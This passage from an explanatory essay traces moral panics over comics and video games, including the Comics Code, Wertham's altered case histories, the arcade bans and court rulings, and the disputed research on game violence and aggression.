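Many of these rules, such as those on the portrayal of marriage, had nothing to do with delinquency. The publishers were answering a wider complaint about morals and respect for authority, much like the conviction that Garland sums up as "It's not just this".

The Code was enforced through the distribution system rather than by law. Thirteen national distributors supplied about 1,350 wholesale outlets, which served around 100,000 newsdealers. The distributors also advanced publishers part of the money for each issue. Wholesalers and newsdealers had dealt with angry parents for six years, and they could now avoid trouble simply by refusing any comic without the Code's seal. A publisher whose comic was refused had no other practical way to reach readers.

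Gaines dropped his horror and crime titles and launched milder ones without the seal, but wholesalers sent back bundles unopened. He then joined the association, but quarrelled with Murphy over a science-fiction story against racial prejudice, which ended by revealing that its astronaut hero was black. Gaines printed the story unchanged and soon gave up comic books. He kept *Mad*, which was outside the Code because he had already turned it into a magazine. Dell never joined the association, but wholesalers carried its comics without the seal because of its good reputation.

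The Code held every comic book, including those for adults, to one standard fit for young children. When video game publishers came under similar pressure in the 1990s, they chose age ratings instead.

### How much the Code did to sales

About 650 comic book titles were on sale in the United States when the hearings began, and by the usual estimate only about 250 remained in 1956. Fans and some historians have blamed Wertham and the Code for the whole collapse, but Harvey, in *Wertham Revisited*, doubts that Wertham caused it alone.

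The market was in trouble before the Code. According to *The Fifth Horseman*, some 500 titles were competing by September 1952 and sales had begun to fall. One publisher, Hillman, dropped its comics and detective magazines at the end of that year. Newsdealers had been returning 40 to 42 per cent of its comics unsold, which was thought to be better than the national average. The number of titles rose again before the hearings, but this may only have worsened the glut.

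Television was spreading at the same time. About 9 per cent of American households had a set in 1950, roughly two-thirds in 1955 and nearly nine in ten in 1960. According to notes from Wertham's clinic, a stepmother reported in February 1951 that her 13-year-old was reading fewer comics because the family now had television.

A third setback came in 1957, when the American News Company, the largest distributor, shut down its wholesale business after an antitrust case and the loss of major clients. Atlas, which later became Marvel, had recently moved its distribution to American News. It had to turn to a distributor owned by a competitor, which would carry only eight of its titles a month.

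The Code and the protests behind it drove vampires and axe murderers from the racks within months. Some publishers had dropped their horror titles even before the Code took effect. Television and distribution troubles cannot explain this disappearance, because they hurt comics of every kind, yet romance, western and talking-animal comics survived. It is much harder to say how much of the general decline the Code caused, because the other causes arrived in the same few years.

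The association loosened the rules in 1971. Vampires and werewolves could return if writers handled them as classic literature had, and criminals could receive some sympathy. That spring Marvel published a Spider-Man story about the dangers of drugs at the request of a federal health department. The Code's administrator refused it the seal, Marvel sold it without one, and the association then changed its policy on drugs. Specialist comic shops, which spread from the 1970s, bought from publishers on different terms and did not care about the seal. Marvel left the scheme in 2001. The Code ended in January 2011, when DC and Archie, the last major members, left. It had lasted 56 years, far longer than the alarm that produced it, and ended more because of changes in retailing than because of any new finding about children.

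### Criminal laws in Canada and Britain

Canada and Britain used criminal law to restrict comics. In November 1948 two boys aged 11 and 13, both heavy readers of comics, shot at a car near Dawson Creek in British Columbia and killed a passenger. Davie Fulton, a member of parliament from the province, proposed a ban, and in 1949 Parliament made it an offence to print, publish or sell a crime comic.

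Fulton told the American senators in 1954 that crime comics had almost disappeared from Canadian newsstands within about a year of the law. So many love, sex and "girlie" magazines replaced them that the Canadian Senate set up a committee to investigate. Then, he said, crime comics gradually returned, along with horror comics. Most of the publishers were in the United States, where Canadian prosecutors couldn't reach them. Customs officers were neither able nor willing to act as censors, and the public had stopped watching the newsstands. Parliament did not repeal the offence until 2018.

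Britain's Children and Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act 1955 followed a campaign by teachers, churches and members of the Communist Party, who objected to American mass culture in general. The Act covers picture stories of crime, cruelty or horror that would tend to corrupt a young reader, and it allows up to four months in prison. Prosecutors need the Attorney General's consent to bring a case. They have hardly ever used the Act, but it is still in force.

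Wertham's figures spread with the campaign. *Crime Comics and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955), a review of his book in the *British Medical Journal*, repeated his claim that crime comics had grown from a tenth of American comic books in 1947 to "the vast majority" in 1954. The Senate committee had published its much lower estimate two months before the review.

### Wertham's method and its critics

Wertham disliked questionnaires because, he argued in *Seduction of the Innocent*, simple questions missed the finer shades of a child's thinking. He believed that "good clinical work is good clinical research", so he and his colleagues studied comics as part of their ordinary practice. They interviewed children and their families, collected school and probation reports, gave intelligence and reading tests, and used drawings and the Rorschach test, in which a patient describes what he sees in ink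 blots. They also read the comics the children mentioned. Few of the children had come to them because of comics. Courts, police and welfare agencies had referred many of them, though Wertham said a large proportion were normal children.

This method can suggest ideas worth testing, but it is a poor way to find out whether comics cause delinquency. If 95 per cent of all children read comics, a psychiatrist who sees 100 delinquents should expect about 95 readers among them even if comics have no effect. To learn anything about cause, he would have to check whether the delinquents read more comics, or more violent ones, than other children of the same age and neighbourhood. Even then, troubled children might simply have sought out violent comics. Wertham said he had used such comparison groups, but as the Senate committee pointed out, he never described them or published his statistics. The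 lack of a proper comparison also weakens some early studies of AI's effects on its users.

One case in the book involves a ten-year-old who could not concentrate at school and saw hostile and destructive images in a Rorschach test. Wertham found that the boy had a difficult father and pored over what Wertham called "murder comics". Wertham decided that the images came mainly from the comics. He may have been right, but one boy's history is not enough to separate the father's influence from that of the comics.

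Wertham also assumed part of his conclusion from the start. He wrote that nothing that occupied a child for several hours a day could be "entirely without influence on him". When colleagues in child care told him they had never seen a child harmed by comics, he replied that they had not looked properly.

Frederic Thrasher, a New York University professor known for his research on gangs, set out most of these objections in December 1949. He wrote that Wertham relied on a few extreme cases and had not published his method, so nobody could check it. Wertham had also made no systematic inventory of what comics contained, so readers could not tell whether his examples were typical. Thrasher concluded that neither Wertham nor anyone else had produced acceptable evidence that comics were, or were not, significantly related to delinquency. He thought comics had become a convenient scapegoat for a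 society that had failed to give its children decent homes and neighbourhoods.

Other specialists agreed with much of this. The sociologist Thomas Ford Hoult surveyed delinquents and could not establish that crime comics had caused their crimes. The psychiatrist David Abrahamsen said he had never examined a child who broke the law because of a comic book. *Collier's*, which had introduced Wertham's theory to the public, ridiculed the alarm in a July 1949 editorial. The main weakness in the evidence was therefore publicly known five years before the hearings, and the senators summarised Thrasher's article in their own report.

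The Child Study Association of America, which advised parents on children's books and defended comics, had taken donations from National Comics, the publisher of Superman, and a member of its staff was on the publisher's payroll. The senators found that the association's reviews understated how much crime and horror was on sale. Its archive at the University of Minnesota Libraries shows that it tried to defend its past work, then took a harder line on "bad comics" as the pressure grew.

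### What Tilley found in the files

Wertham died in 1981 and left more than 200 boxes of papers to the Library of Congress, which did not open them to most researchers until 2010. Tilley went to look for the many letters from librarians that Wertham implied he had received, and found perhaps a dozen. While reading the case files, she recognised children from *Seduction of the Innocent*. She photocopied the notes and interview transcripts and compared each child's records with the corresponding passages in the book.

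The clearest case is Carlisle, a 15-year-old whom Wertham was treating for truancy, petty theft and gang membership. He brought three comics to one session and said that one of them, *Crime Must Pay the Penalty*, showed how to carry out burglaries and hold-ups. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, Wertham divided Carlisle's remarks among what appear to be five boys, aged 13 to 15, in different settings, so a reader would take them as independent accounts. Wertham also left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery "in the movies".

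Another boy, aged 13, was on probation and in counselling for sexually abusing a younger boy. Wertham presented him as especially devoted to *Batman* and used him to argue that the comic encouraged homosexuality, which psychiatrists then regarded as a disorder. According to the notes, the boy preferred *Superman*, *Crime Does Not Pay* and war comics. Wertham also did not mention that, according to the notes, the other boy had earlier sexually assaulted him.

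Tilley (2019), in *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham's lies*, compared Wertham's files on three more children with his published accounts of them. One was Richard, whom Wertham renamed Gerald. In the book, Gerald is an 11-year-old shoplifter who fires an air gun at a policeman and has learned contempt for the law from comics. In the files, Richard was 12 and one of eight boys there that night, and a boy named Paul fired the gun. Richard did not own one. He was a patient of Wertham's colleague Hilde Mosse, and he liked Captain Marvel comics best because the heroes were ordinary people who became strong and fought "the bad guys". Older boys had attacked and humiliated him when he was eight.

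Vivian, the girl whose family had bought a television, was 13, but Wertham gave her age as 12. He called her an expert on love comics and said she had read about a stolen bracelet in one. She had read about it in *Crime Does Not Pay*, and one of the other publications she named was a women's magazine with no comics in it. He left out that her stepmother had beaten her at least once and wanted to put her in an institution. The third child, Ralph, was 13, but the book gave his age as 11. Making all three children younger made their stories more alarming.

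Wertham may also have inflated his numbers. He wrote of "many thousands" of young patients, but Tilley thought he might have seen hundreds at the Harlem clinic, according to a newspaper report reproduced by the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2013).

Tilley is less reliable when she offers her own explanations. She suggests that Ralph, who half-strangled a younger boy, was probably copying treatment he had suffered himself, and that comics gave Richard a sense of hope. These are guesses from sparse notes, as Wertham's were, but her comparison of the notes with his book does not depend on them.

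The alterations do not show that comics were harmless, but they mean that nobody can use the book's cases as evidence of harm without checking the files. Some of the evidence was unaltered, as Tilley says, and Carlisle did tell his psychiatrist that a comic had taught him about burglary. Nobody knew in 1954, or knows now, whether he would have learned it elsewhere or committed fewer crimes without the comic. Even without the alterations, the book's method could not have settled whether comics caused harm, as Thrasher had explained.

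### Wertham's defenders

Comics Beat's *The Legal View Wertham Was Right* answered Tilley in 2013. It objected that she had condemned Wertham on a few anecdotes instead of counting all his factual claims and calculating how many had a credible basis. It also pointed out that Wertham had acknowledged drawing on colleagues' cases and had never claimed that comics alone turned children into criminals. In a comment below the article, its author added that writers often reshape case histories, especially to protect patients.

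The first objection is fair, because nobody has published a full count of the altered cases, so their share remains uncertain. Privacy explains some of the changes, such as Richard's new name and perhaps the children's ages, but not why Wertham put the gun in Richard's hands or turned one witness into five. Those changes made his argument considerably stronger without helping to hide the patients' identities.

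The communications scholar Bart Beaty had offered a more substantial defence before Tilley's study, in *Fredric Wertham and the Critique of Mass Culture* (2005). Beaty read Wertham as a progressive social critic who wanted to know how a whole culture of violence and prejudice shaped children. On this reading, American media researchers dismissed Wertham partly because they had come to accept only surveys and experiments as science, which excluded his clinical approach. Beaty's account helps to explain why Wertham wrote about racial stereotypes in comics when few other critics did, and why he blamed the industry rather than the children. It defends his questions and his place in the history of ideas, but it does not make the altered cases reliable evidence.

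Wertham's work against school segregation came from the same outlook. His Harlem clinic charged patients 25 cents, or nothing if they could not pay. In 1951, at the request of lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, he and his colleagues examined black and white children from Delaware, and he testified that segregated schooling damaged their mental health. The state court ordered two white schools to admit the black pupils who had sued. The case went to the United States Supreme Court as part of *Brown v. Board of Education*. The justices ruled against school segregation on 17 May 1954, less than four weeks after Wertham had testified about comics, and quoted the Delaware judge's finding in a footnote.

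## Arcade and video games: town bans, court rulings and disputed studies

*Death Race*, an arcade game released in 1976, caused the first national outcry over a video game in the United States. In 1981 and 1982, parents and town councils blamed arcades in general for truancy, theft and drug use. In the 1990s, the main complaint became violence on the screen. That complaint led to age ratings, a Supreme Court case and a long scientific dispute. Studies have not shown that games cause violent crime, but researchers still disagree about whether violent games slightly increase milder forms of aggression.

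### Death Race and its sales

In *Death Race*, the player steered a blocky car and tried to run over stick figures, which turned into cross-shaped tombstones when hit. The manufacturer, a small Californian firm called Exidy, said the figures were gremlins. But it had borrowed the name from *Death Race 2000*, a film in which racing drivers score points by killing pedestrians, and critics thought the figures were pedestrians too.

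The game attracted little notice until July 1976, when Wendy Walker of the Associated Press questioned whether it was suitable for children. Hundreds of newspapers printed her article. The National Safety Council, which campaigns against accidents, took up the issue that winter. Its research manager, the psychologist Gerald Driessen, told *The New York Times* that television violence was passive, whereas a player of this game "takes the first step to creating violence". He did not expect most players to drive at pedestrians. "But one in a thousand?" he asked. "One in a million?" He also cited the nearly 9,000 pedestrian deaths of the past year, though these are not evidence of the game's effects.

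Exidy's defence was not entirely candid either. Its general manager said a struck gremlin only made a "beep", and that the company could have added screams for eight dollars. Engineer Howell Ivy has since said he replaced an earlier game's crash sounds with screams. The Video Game History Foundation's *The Media vs. Death Race* reproduces a page of the service manual with settings for "scream modulation".

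Other violent games on sale in 1976, including tank battles, aerial dogfights and a Western gunfight, caused no comparable fuss. The game historian Kocurek argues in *The Agony and the Exidy* that war and the Wild West were familiar settings for violence, while running down pedestrians for fun broke the accepted rules. If she is right, the critics were reacting more to the meaning of the violence than to the amount.

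*Death Race* sold poorly before the outcry and better afterwards, but people who worked at Exidy disagree about the numbers. Paul Jacobs, its head of marketing, said the company shipped 200 machines in the first three months and eventually sold 3,000, a third of them as circuit boards abroad. A programmer remembered a first run of 1,000 and two later runs that added another 1,000. Exidy's founder put the total at 1,000, and a former executive put it at 6,500. The Video Game History Foundation thinks about 2,000 cabinets is most likely.

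So the publicity may have doubled sales or multiplied them many times over. Ivy says sales rose only slightly, and that the real benefit was making Exidy's name known nationally, which brought the firm new distributors almost immediately. Exidy stopped making the game in 1977.

### The campaign against arcades

*Space Invaders* arrived from Japan in 1978, and video games soon spread to laundromats, cinemas, convenience stores and shopping-mall arcades. In 1982 Americans put about $5 billion in quarters into a million machines, according to *Pac-Man Perils*, an edition of the public television news programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report.

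Most of the complaints repeated those about pinball. Critics said children were spending their lunch money, skipping school and mixing with criminals. Heard (1981), in *Court To Rule on Age-Limit Law for Video-Game Parlors*, wrote that police in Providence, Rhode Island, had reportedly arrested 20 adolescents in three weeks for stealing a total of $200 from parking meters. The police said the thieves fed the coins straight into game machines. Several leading researchers on children and television told Heard that they knew of no documented evidence linking the games to the troubles parents described.

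Ronnie Lamm, a mother of two and president of a parent-teacher association on Long Island, became one of the best-known campaigners. She won a six-month halt to new game permits in the town of Brookhaven, as 2 Warps to Neptune's *TV News Story, 1981* (2013) recounts. In December 1982 the town passed a permanent law that restricted opening hours, kept machines away from schools and playgrounds, and taxed each one.

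Lamm said on *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* that she had not originally seen the games as a major problem. She first worried about supervision, because a 16-year-old giving out change in a laundromat could hardly look after ten children around three machines. After reading more and hearing from parents in other countries, she also objected to the violence and to children "responding to machinery, not to people". She said she did not need to stop her own children from playing, because gymnastics, saxophone lessons and computer courses kept them busy.

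Glen Braswell, who spoke for the manufacturers on the same programme, accepted part of her case. He did not oppose keeping arcades out of residential areas, and said his association had helped San Francisco pass a ban on schoolchildren playing during school hours. He objected to age limits, which some towns set very high. Willingboro, New Jersey, for example, barred anyone under 21.

A public-relations executive for the industry told Heard (1982), in *Stay Clear of Video-Game Conflicts, Researcher Warns School*, that by April 1982 every state except possibly Hawaii had local restrictions. These restrictions ranged from licence fees and limits on the number of machines to outright bans. Some of these laws outlasted the alarm. In 1987 the Town of Brookhaven (1987) adopted another law on amusement devices, partly to protect adolescents from "abuses associated with uncontrolled use".

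Malaysia went further, banning imports of arcade machines in October 1982 and giving arcade owners a year to close. Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines had taken similar action earlier that year. Before the Malaysian ban, a consumer group there had made the case against video games in a six-page memorandum, which Multinational Monitor's *Video Games Under Fire* (1982) summarises. The group blamed the games for hunger, theft, gambling and the loss of traditional games. It also told of two children so absorbed in a game that they did not notice their baby brother falling down the stairs.

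### The Surgeon General's remark

C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, made the most authoritative accusation against video games and withdrew it within a day. On 9 November 1982 he lectured on family violence at a psychiatric institute in Pittsburgh, and an audience member asked whether video games led to violence. In notes accompanying the National Library of Medicine's *Family Violence*, Koop recalled answering yes and saying that anyone could see the connection in how a child behaved at the machine.

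An Associated Press report, published in The Michigan Daily as *Surg. Gen. attacks video craze* (1982), quoted Surgeon General C. Everett Koop as saying that children were into the games "body and soul" and that there was "nothing constructive" in them. Koop admitted that he had no scientific evidence but, according to Bunk's *When the Surgeon General Warned About Pac-Man*, predicted that it would arrive soon.

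Atari, which had about 70 per cent of the home video market, and trade associations protested. The next day Koop called his answer an "off-the-cuff comment" and a "purely personal judgment" that did not represent the Public Health Service. He later wrote that his department had received two lawsuits from makers or sellers of games by the next morning. He also recalled making many of the same comments to paediatricians two weeks earlier without any fuss.

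An industry spokesman told Multinational Monitor that the episode had been "on balance very helpful". It let manufacturers point out that the country's most prominent health official had no evidence. But Koop's retraction did not show that games were harmless, and he later encouraged research on the question.

### Mesquite and Marshfield in court

Mesquite, a suburb of Dallas, had barred unaccompanied children under 17 from playing coin-operated games since 1973, five years before *Space Invaders* came out. In 1976 the city agreed to exempt Aladdin's Castle, a chain that wanted to open an arcade in a shopping mall. The company signed a ten-year lease and spent $80,000 on the premises. The city manager then refused it a licence because the police chief believed that its parent company, the pinball manufacturer Bally, was part of the Mafia. A jury had acquitted Bally and its president of federal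 racketeering charges. After a state court ordered the city to issue the licence, the council restored the age limit, which it knew would make the arcade unprofitable.

The city said the age limit would prevent truancy and keep children away from people who promoted gambling and drugs. Its evidence was that young people gathered in arcades, that police had made several truancy arrests in them (none at Aladdin's), and that one truant was receiving free school lunches. The trial judge called these "incredibly slender reeds" but upheld the limit, because American courts usually require only a rational connection between such a law and a legitimate purpose.

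In *Aladdin's Castle, Inc. v. City of Mesquite* (1980), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that the city's age limit for arcades violated both the federal and Texas constitutions. The judges reasoned that a ban covering weekends and holidays could not be aimed at truancy, and that children had found places to play truant before arcades existed.

When the city appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice John Paul Stevens asked why its reasoning would not apply to miniature golf, and Chief Justice Warren Burger asked whether Mesquite would close parks to children if drug dealers used them. In *City of Mesquite v. Aladdin's Castle, Inc.* (1982), the justices ruled that the city could tell its police chief to investigate an applicant's "connections with criminal elements", even though the phrase was vague, but they did not decide whether the age limit violated the U.S. Constitution.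 They sent that part of the case back because they could not tell whether the appeals court had relied on Texas law alone or on federal law too. If Texas law was enough to strike down the age limit, they did not need to decide the federal question.

The 1982 decision therefore neither upheld age limits for arcades nor gave children a constitutional right to play. After further argument, the Fifth Circuit left its earlier ruling in place in *Aladdin's Castle, Inc. v. City of Mesquite* (1983), so Mesquite's limit remained unconstitutional.

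Marshfield, a seaside town in Massachusetts, won a similar case. In June 1982 its town meeting banned almost all commercial amusement machines. Thomas Jackson, the retired narcotics agent who proposed the ban, said the games were addictive and attracted gambling and drugs, according to Engadget's *Massachusetts town lifts 32-year ban on arcade games* (2014). Local businesses sued and showed the court a videotape of five games as evidence that games expressed ideas and deserved free-speech protection.

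In *Marshfield Family Skateland, Inc. v. Marshfield* (1983), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, rejected the claim that video games were protected speech. The judges described the games as "only technologically advanced pinball machines", though they allowed that later games might contain enough expression to qualify. The town therefore needed only a rational reason for its ban. The judges accepted noise, traffic and the difficulty of policing large numbers of young summer visitors, and did not ask whether games caused addiction or crime.

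Mesquite and Marshfield relied on equally weak evidence about children. Marshfield won largely because the Massachusetts judges would accept any plausible public benefit, while the federal judges in the Mesquite case looked closely at how well the ban served its stated aims.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the Marshfield case. Residents voted to keep the ban in 1994 and again in 2011, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Massachusetts town lifts arcade game ban*. In 2011 the chair of the town's board spoke of "the whole hysteria back in 1982", when people feared that children would steal from their parents. The town already allowed Keno, a lottery game, according to InterGame's *Arcade game ban could be lifted*. The motion to repeal still failed by 655 votes to 554. A resident's petition succeeded in 2014 by 203 votes to 175, long after most arcades had closed.

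### What researchers found in the arcades

Most research at the time of the bans was small and quick. In early 1982 B. David Brooks, a former school principal, spent 30 hours watching and interviewing players, shopkeepers and customers in suburban shops. He found some evidence that children spent lunch money on the games but none that the games increased truancy, theft or drinking, and Atari published his preliminary report.

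New York State's drug agency sent undercover observers to 102 arcades and other businesses in New York City that had at least four game machines. They saw drug use or sales inside or directly outside 66 per cent of them, including cocaine at 40 per cent and heroin at 25 per cent. About 40 per cent of those playing during school hours looked young enough to be in school. The agency's research director said the problem had "nothing to do with the machines" and blamed poor supervision, because the observers saw no drug use in well-lit places with adults in charge. The survey covered only places with machines, so it is not evidence that drugs were more common there than in other places where teenagers gathered.

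These findings support Lamm's first complaint better than her later ones. A badly run arcade could be dangerous for a child whatever was on the screen, and better supervision was a more direct remedy than a ban.

Psychologists and educators met at Harvard in May 1983 to discuss video games. Foreman (1983), in *Researchers Cite Merits of Youths’ Video Games*, reported general agreement that the games did not have the bad influence many adults assumed, although speakers thought too many were violent. Brooks told the meeting that arcades were no danger to young people. One of his reasons, according to Time's *Donkey Kong Goes to Harvard*, was that nobody can play well when drunk or high.

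Atari's executives had suggested the conference, and the company contributed $40,000. Atari's research institute had also given out about $1 million in grants in a year and a half, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Scholars Look at Games People Play*. Comic book publishers had likewise paid some of their defenders. Much of the reassuring evidence on video games came from people with ties to the largest company in the business, though that does not make the findings wrong.

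Egli and Meyers (1984), in *The role of video game playing in adolescent life*, surveyed young players in arcades with the owners' cooperation. They found no problems associated with time spent playing, though about 10 per cent of players seemed somewhat compulsive. The survey could not show whether the games caused the compulsive behaviour.

The alarm faded with these questions unanswered. The American market for home games collapsed in 1983, and by the usual estimate annual sales fell from about $3 billion that year to $100 million in 1985. Arcades lost business too. When the market recovered, led by Nintendo's home console, children were playing in their living rooms, where town councils had no power over them. Reason's *A Short History of Game Panics* notes that parents then began to worry about children who never left the house. This shift fits Orben's account, in which people move on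 to a new worry, better than Grady and Castro's, in which experience reassures them.

### The Senate hearings and the ratings board

Home games were growing more violent and more realistic. The psychologist Griffiths reported that a 1991 study of 47 leading Nintendo games found only seven without violence. In December 1993 Senator Joe Lieberman held a hearing that concentrated on *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game whose Sega version showed splattered blood and decapitation, and *Night Trap*, an interactive horror film. Another senator described *Night Trap* as an effort to trap and kill women, although the player's task was to rescue them. Its sales rose sharply afterward.

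Lieberman opened by citing recent crimes, including a girl's abduction and a mass shooting on a commuter train, and said that violent games taught children "to enjoy inflicting torture". Senator Herb Kohl warned the companies, "If you don't do something about it, we will", and a few months later he and Lieberman introduced a bill to create a government ratings system. The industry set up its own Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994 to avoid government ratings.

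Unlike the Comics Code, the new board sorted games by age, so a publisher could sell a bloody game with an M rating, for players aged 17 and over. The ratings had no legal force, and large retailers chose whether to enforce them. Kocurek notes that only 5 per cent of the games rated in 2010 received an M, but that half of that year's ten best-sellers did.

Concern revived after two students murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. Both had played *Doom*, a shooting game that millions of other boys played without ever shooting anyone. Several states and cities tried to restrict sales of violent games to minors, but courts repeatedly blocked the restrictions.

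### Why the Supreme Court rejected the studies

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of certain violent games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. The Supreme Court struck down the law by seven votes to two on 27 June 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that games, like books and films, communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and that they are equally protected as speech. American courts now have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech too.

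Governments can keep some sexual material from children, but Scalia found no tradition of specially limiting their access to depictions of violence. He pointed out that fairy tales are full of violence, and recalled earlier campaigns against crime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books, including Wertham's Senate testimony.

California therefore had to show that it faced a real problem and that its restriction was necessary to solve it. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators could act on a prediction drawn from competing studies. It relied mainly on the work of the psychologist Craig Anderson. The majority rejected this evidence for three reasons:

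- Most of the studies were correlational, so they could not show whether games made children aggressive or aggressive children chose violent games.
- The effects in the experiments were tiny. Scalia gave the example of participants who made louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game.
- Anderson had testified that the effects were about the same size as those of television violence, and that he had found similar effects from cartoons and even from a picture of a gun.

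The last point damaged the law most, because if cartoons were as harmful as games, a state that restricted only games was either not serious about the harm or singling out a medium it disliked. The law also let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child the supposedly dangerous game.

The ruling was about what a government must prove before it restricts speech, so it did not establish that games had no effect. Two of the seven justices who voted against the law, Samuel Alito and John Roberts, would have struck it down only because it was too vague, and Alito warned against assuming that new technology was just like the old. Justice Stephen Breyer attached long lists of studies on both sides to his dissent. He thought judges lacked the expertise to settle the dispute and should have deferred to the legislature.

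### How psychologists measured aggression

Researchers cannot let participants hit each other, so they measure aggression indirectly. In the most common test, a participant plays a game and then competes against an unseen opponent to press a button faster. Before each round, the participant sets the volume and length of the noise blast the loser will hear through headphones. The opponent does not exist, and researchers measure aggression by these settings. In other tests, participants decide how much hot sauce a stranger who dislikes spicy food must eat, or complete word fragments that could become violent words.

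In 2000, Anderson and Karen Dill used the noise test in an influential experiment with 210 students, some of whom played the shooting game *Wolfenstein 3D* and others the puzzle game *Myst*. After losing a round, the *Wolfenstein* players set longer blasts than the *Myst* players, but not significantly louder ones. After winning a round, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Critics object that blasting someone with noise is very different from punching them, because participants have permission to do it, cannot see anyone suffer and may only be trying to distract a rival. Defenders reply that people who give louder blasts also tend to report more aggression in daily life, and that most laboratory measures are artificial.

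The scoring is harder to defend. A researcher can score the volume, the length, the first round, the average of all rounds or some combination. In 2014 the psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues showed that different choices applied to the same data could lead to different conclusions. Elson has since counted more than 150 scoring methods in about 130 publications. A researcher who tries several methods and reports the one that shows an effect can, without intending to mislead, report an effect that doesn't exist.

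Violent games also tend to be faster, harder and more competitive than the non-violent games they are compared with. In 2011, Paul Adachi and Teena Willoughby compared a violent and a non-violent game that were matched for competitiveness. They measured aggression by how much hot sauce players served to someone who disliked spicy food, and found no difference between the two games.

*Boom, Headshot!* (2012), a study by Jodi Whitaker and Brad Bushman, reported that students who had played a violent shooting game with a pistol-shaped controller were better at hitting a mannequin in the head with a realistic gun. Elson and another psychologist, Patrick Markey, noticed irregularities in the data. The original records were no longer available to check, and the journal retracted the article in January 2017. Ohio State University later revoked Whitaker's doctorate. Bushman then published a new experiment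 with a similar result, but both experiments tested whether games train marksmanship, so neither could show that games make anyone want to shoot.

### What the combined studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect size, which measures how strongly two things are related. Researchers in this field usually report it as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion.

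In 2010, Anderson and seven colleagues published the largest meta-analysis, covering more than 130,000 participants from Western countries and Japan. In the studies they judged best, playing violent video games correlated with aggressive behaviour at .21 in experiments, .26 in surveys taken at one time and .20 in studies that followed people over time. Across all the studies of aggressive behaviour, the correlation was about .19.

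Christopher Ferguson, a long-standing critic of this research, combined 101 studies of children and adolescents in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (2015) and found a much lower correlation with aggression, .06. Where possible he used results that controlled for other influences, such as sex and family background. Boys play violent games more and get into more fights, so a raw correlation partly reflects the difference between boys and girls.

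Suppose we divide young people into two equal groups by how much they play violent video games. If playing were unrelated to aggression, 50 per cent of the heavier players would be in the more aggressive half of all the young people. A correlation of .06 would raise that to about 52 per cent, and a correlation of .19 to about 56 per cent.

Unpublished studies account for part of the gap. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so the average effect in published experiments is likely to be too high. In 2017 Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed Anderson's data with newer methods for detecting this bias. They found substantial bias in the experiments and, after correcting for it, estimated that the effect on aggressive behaviour was very small. The experiments that Anderson's team had rated as best showed more signs of bias than the rest. The survey correlations seemed largely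 free of it, but surveys are weaker evidence about cause.

One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers commit to a method and analysis before they see the data, so they cannot choose whichever analysis gives a striking result. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein preregistered a 2019 study of 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. The teenagers named the games they had recently played, and the researchers classified the violence by official age ratings instead of asking the players to judge it. A parent or carer reported on each teenager's aggressive behaviour over the past month. Przybylski and Weinstein found no relation between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour.

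This is good evidence against a correlation as large as .19. It is much weaker evidence against Ferguson's .06, because a study with about 1,000 participants would fail to detect a true correlation that small roughly half the time.

In 2013, more than 200 scholars asked the American Psychological Association to abandon its earlier statements on media violence. In a 2015 resolution, the association concluded that research had shown a link between violent games and increased aggression, but that there was too little evidence about criminal violence. When it revised the resolution in March 2020, it kept the claim of a small, reliable association with aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing, and added that blaming violence on video games was "not scientifically sound".

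In *Video Game Play*, Markey (2020) treated many fears about games as myths and drew attention to the benefits of playing.

### The case for a small effect

The best evidence for a small effect comes from studies that follow the same young people over months or years, because they can account for how aggressive each person was at the start. In 2018 Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 such studies, with more than 17,000 participants aged 9 to 19. They looked only at physical aggression, such as hitting someone or being sent to the school principal for fighting, which avoids the dispute over using noise blasts to measure aggression. Participants who played violent games more often became slightly more aggressive than others who started at the same level. The effect was about .11 on a scale comparable to a correlation, and .08 after allowing for other influences.

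Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Ferguson, all sceptics, analysed 28 long-term studies in 2020 and found a correlation of .06 between playing violent games and aggression. By then the two sides had almost the same estimate and disagreed mainly about how to interpret it. In 2019, Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele, statisticians who had taken no part in the dispute, had re-examined the competing meta-analyses and concluded that, according to all of them, violent games increase aggressive behaviour in the great majority of settings, but almost always by very little.

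Even a very small effect could mean many more fights when hundreds of millions of people play. Hours of practice at anything probably have some influence on behaviour, but Wertham used much the same argument about comics, and it cannot establish how large the influence is.

The sceptics' best reply is that some unmeasured difference between the children could explain an effect as small as .06 or .08. Impulsive children, for instance, may both choose violent games and become more aggressive as they grow up. Drummond and colleagues also found smaller effects in studies with longer follow-ups, where effects should be larger if harm accumulates with play.

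Long experiments would be more informative, but few exist. In one published in 2019, Simone Kühn and colleagues had adults play the violent *Grand Theft Auto V*, the peaceful *Sims 3* or no game for two months. Only three of 208 statistical tests suggested a harmful change from violent play, fewer than chance would normally produce. The experiment had fewer than a hundred participants, all adults, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size that the long-term studies report in children.

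Crime figures cannot confirm or rule out an effect that small, but they make a large one hard to believe. Arrests of American minors for violent crimes fell by more than half between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s, while violent games became more popular and far more realistic than those Lieberman had shown the Senate.

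## Companion chatbots and children

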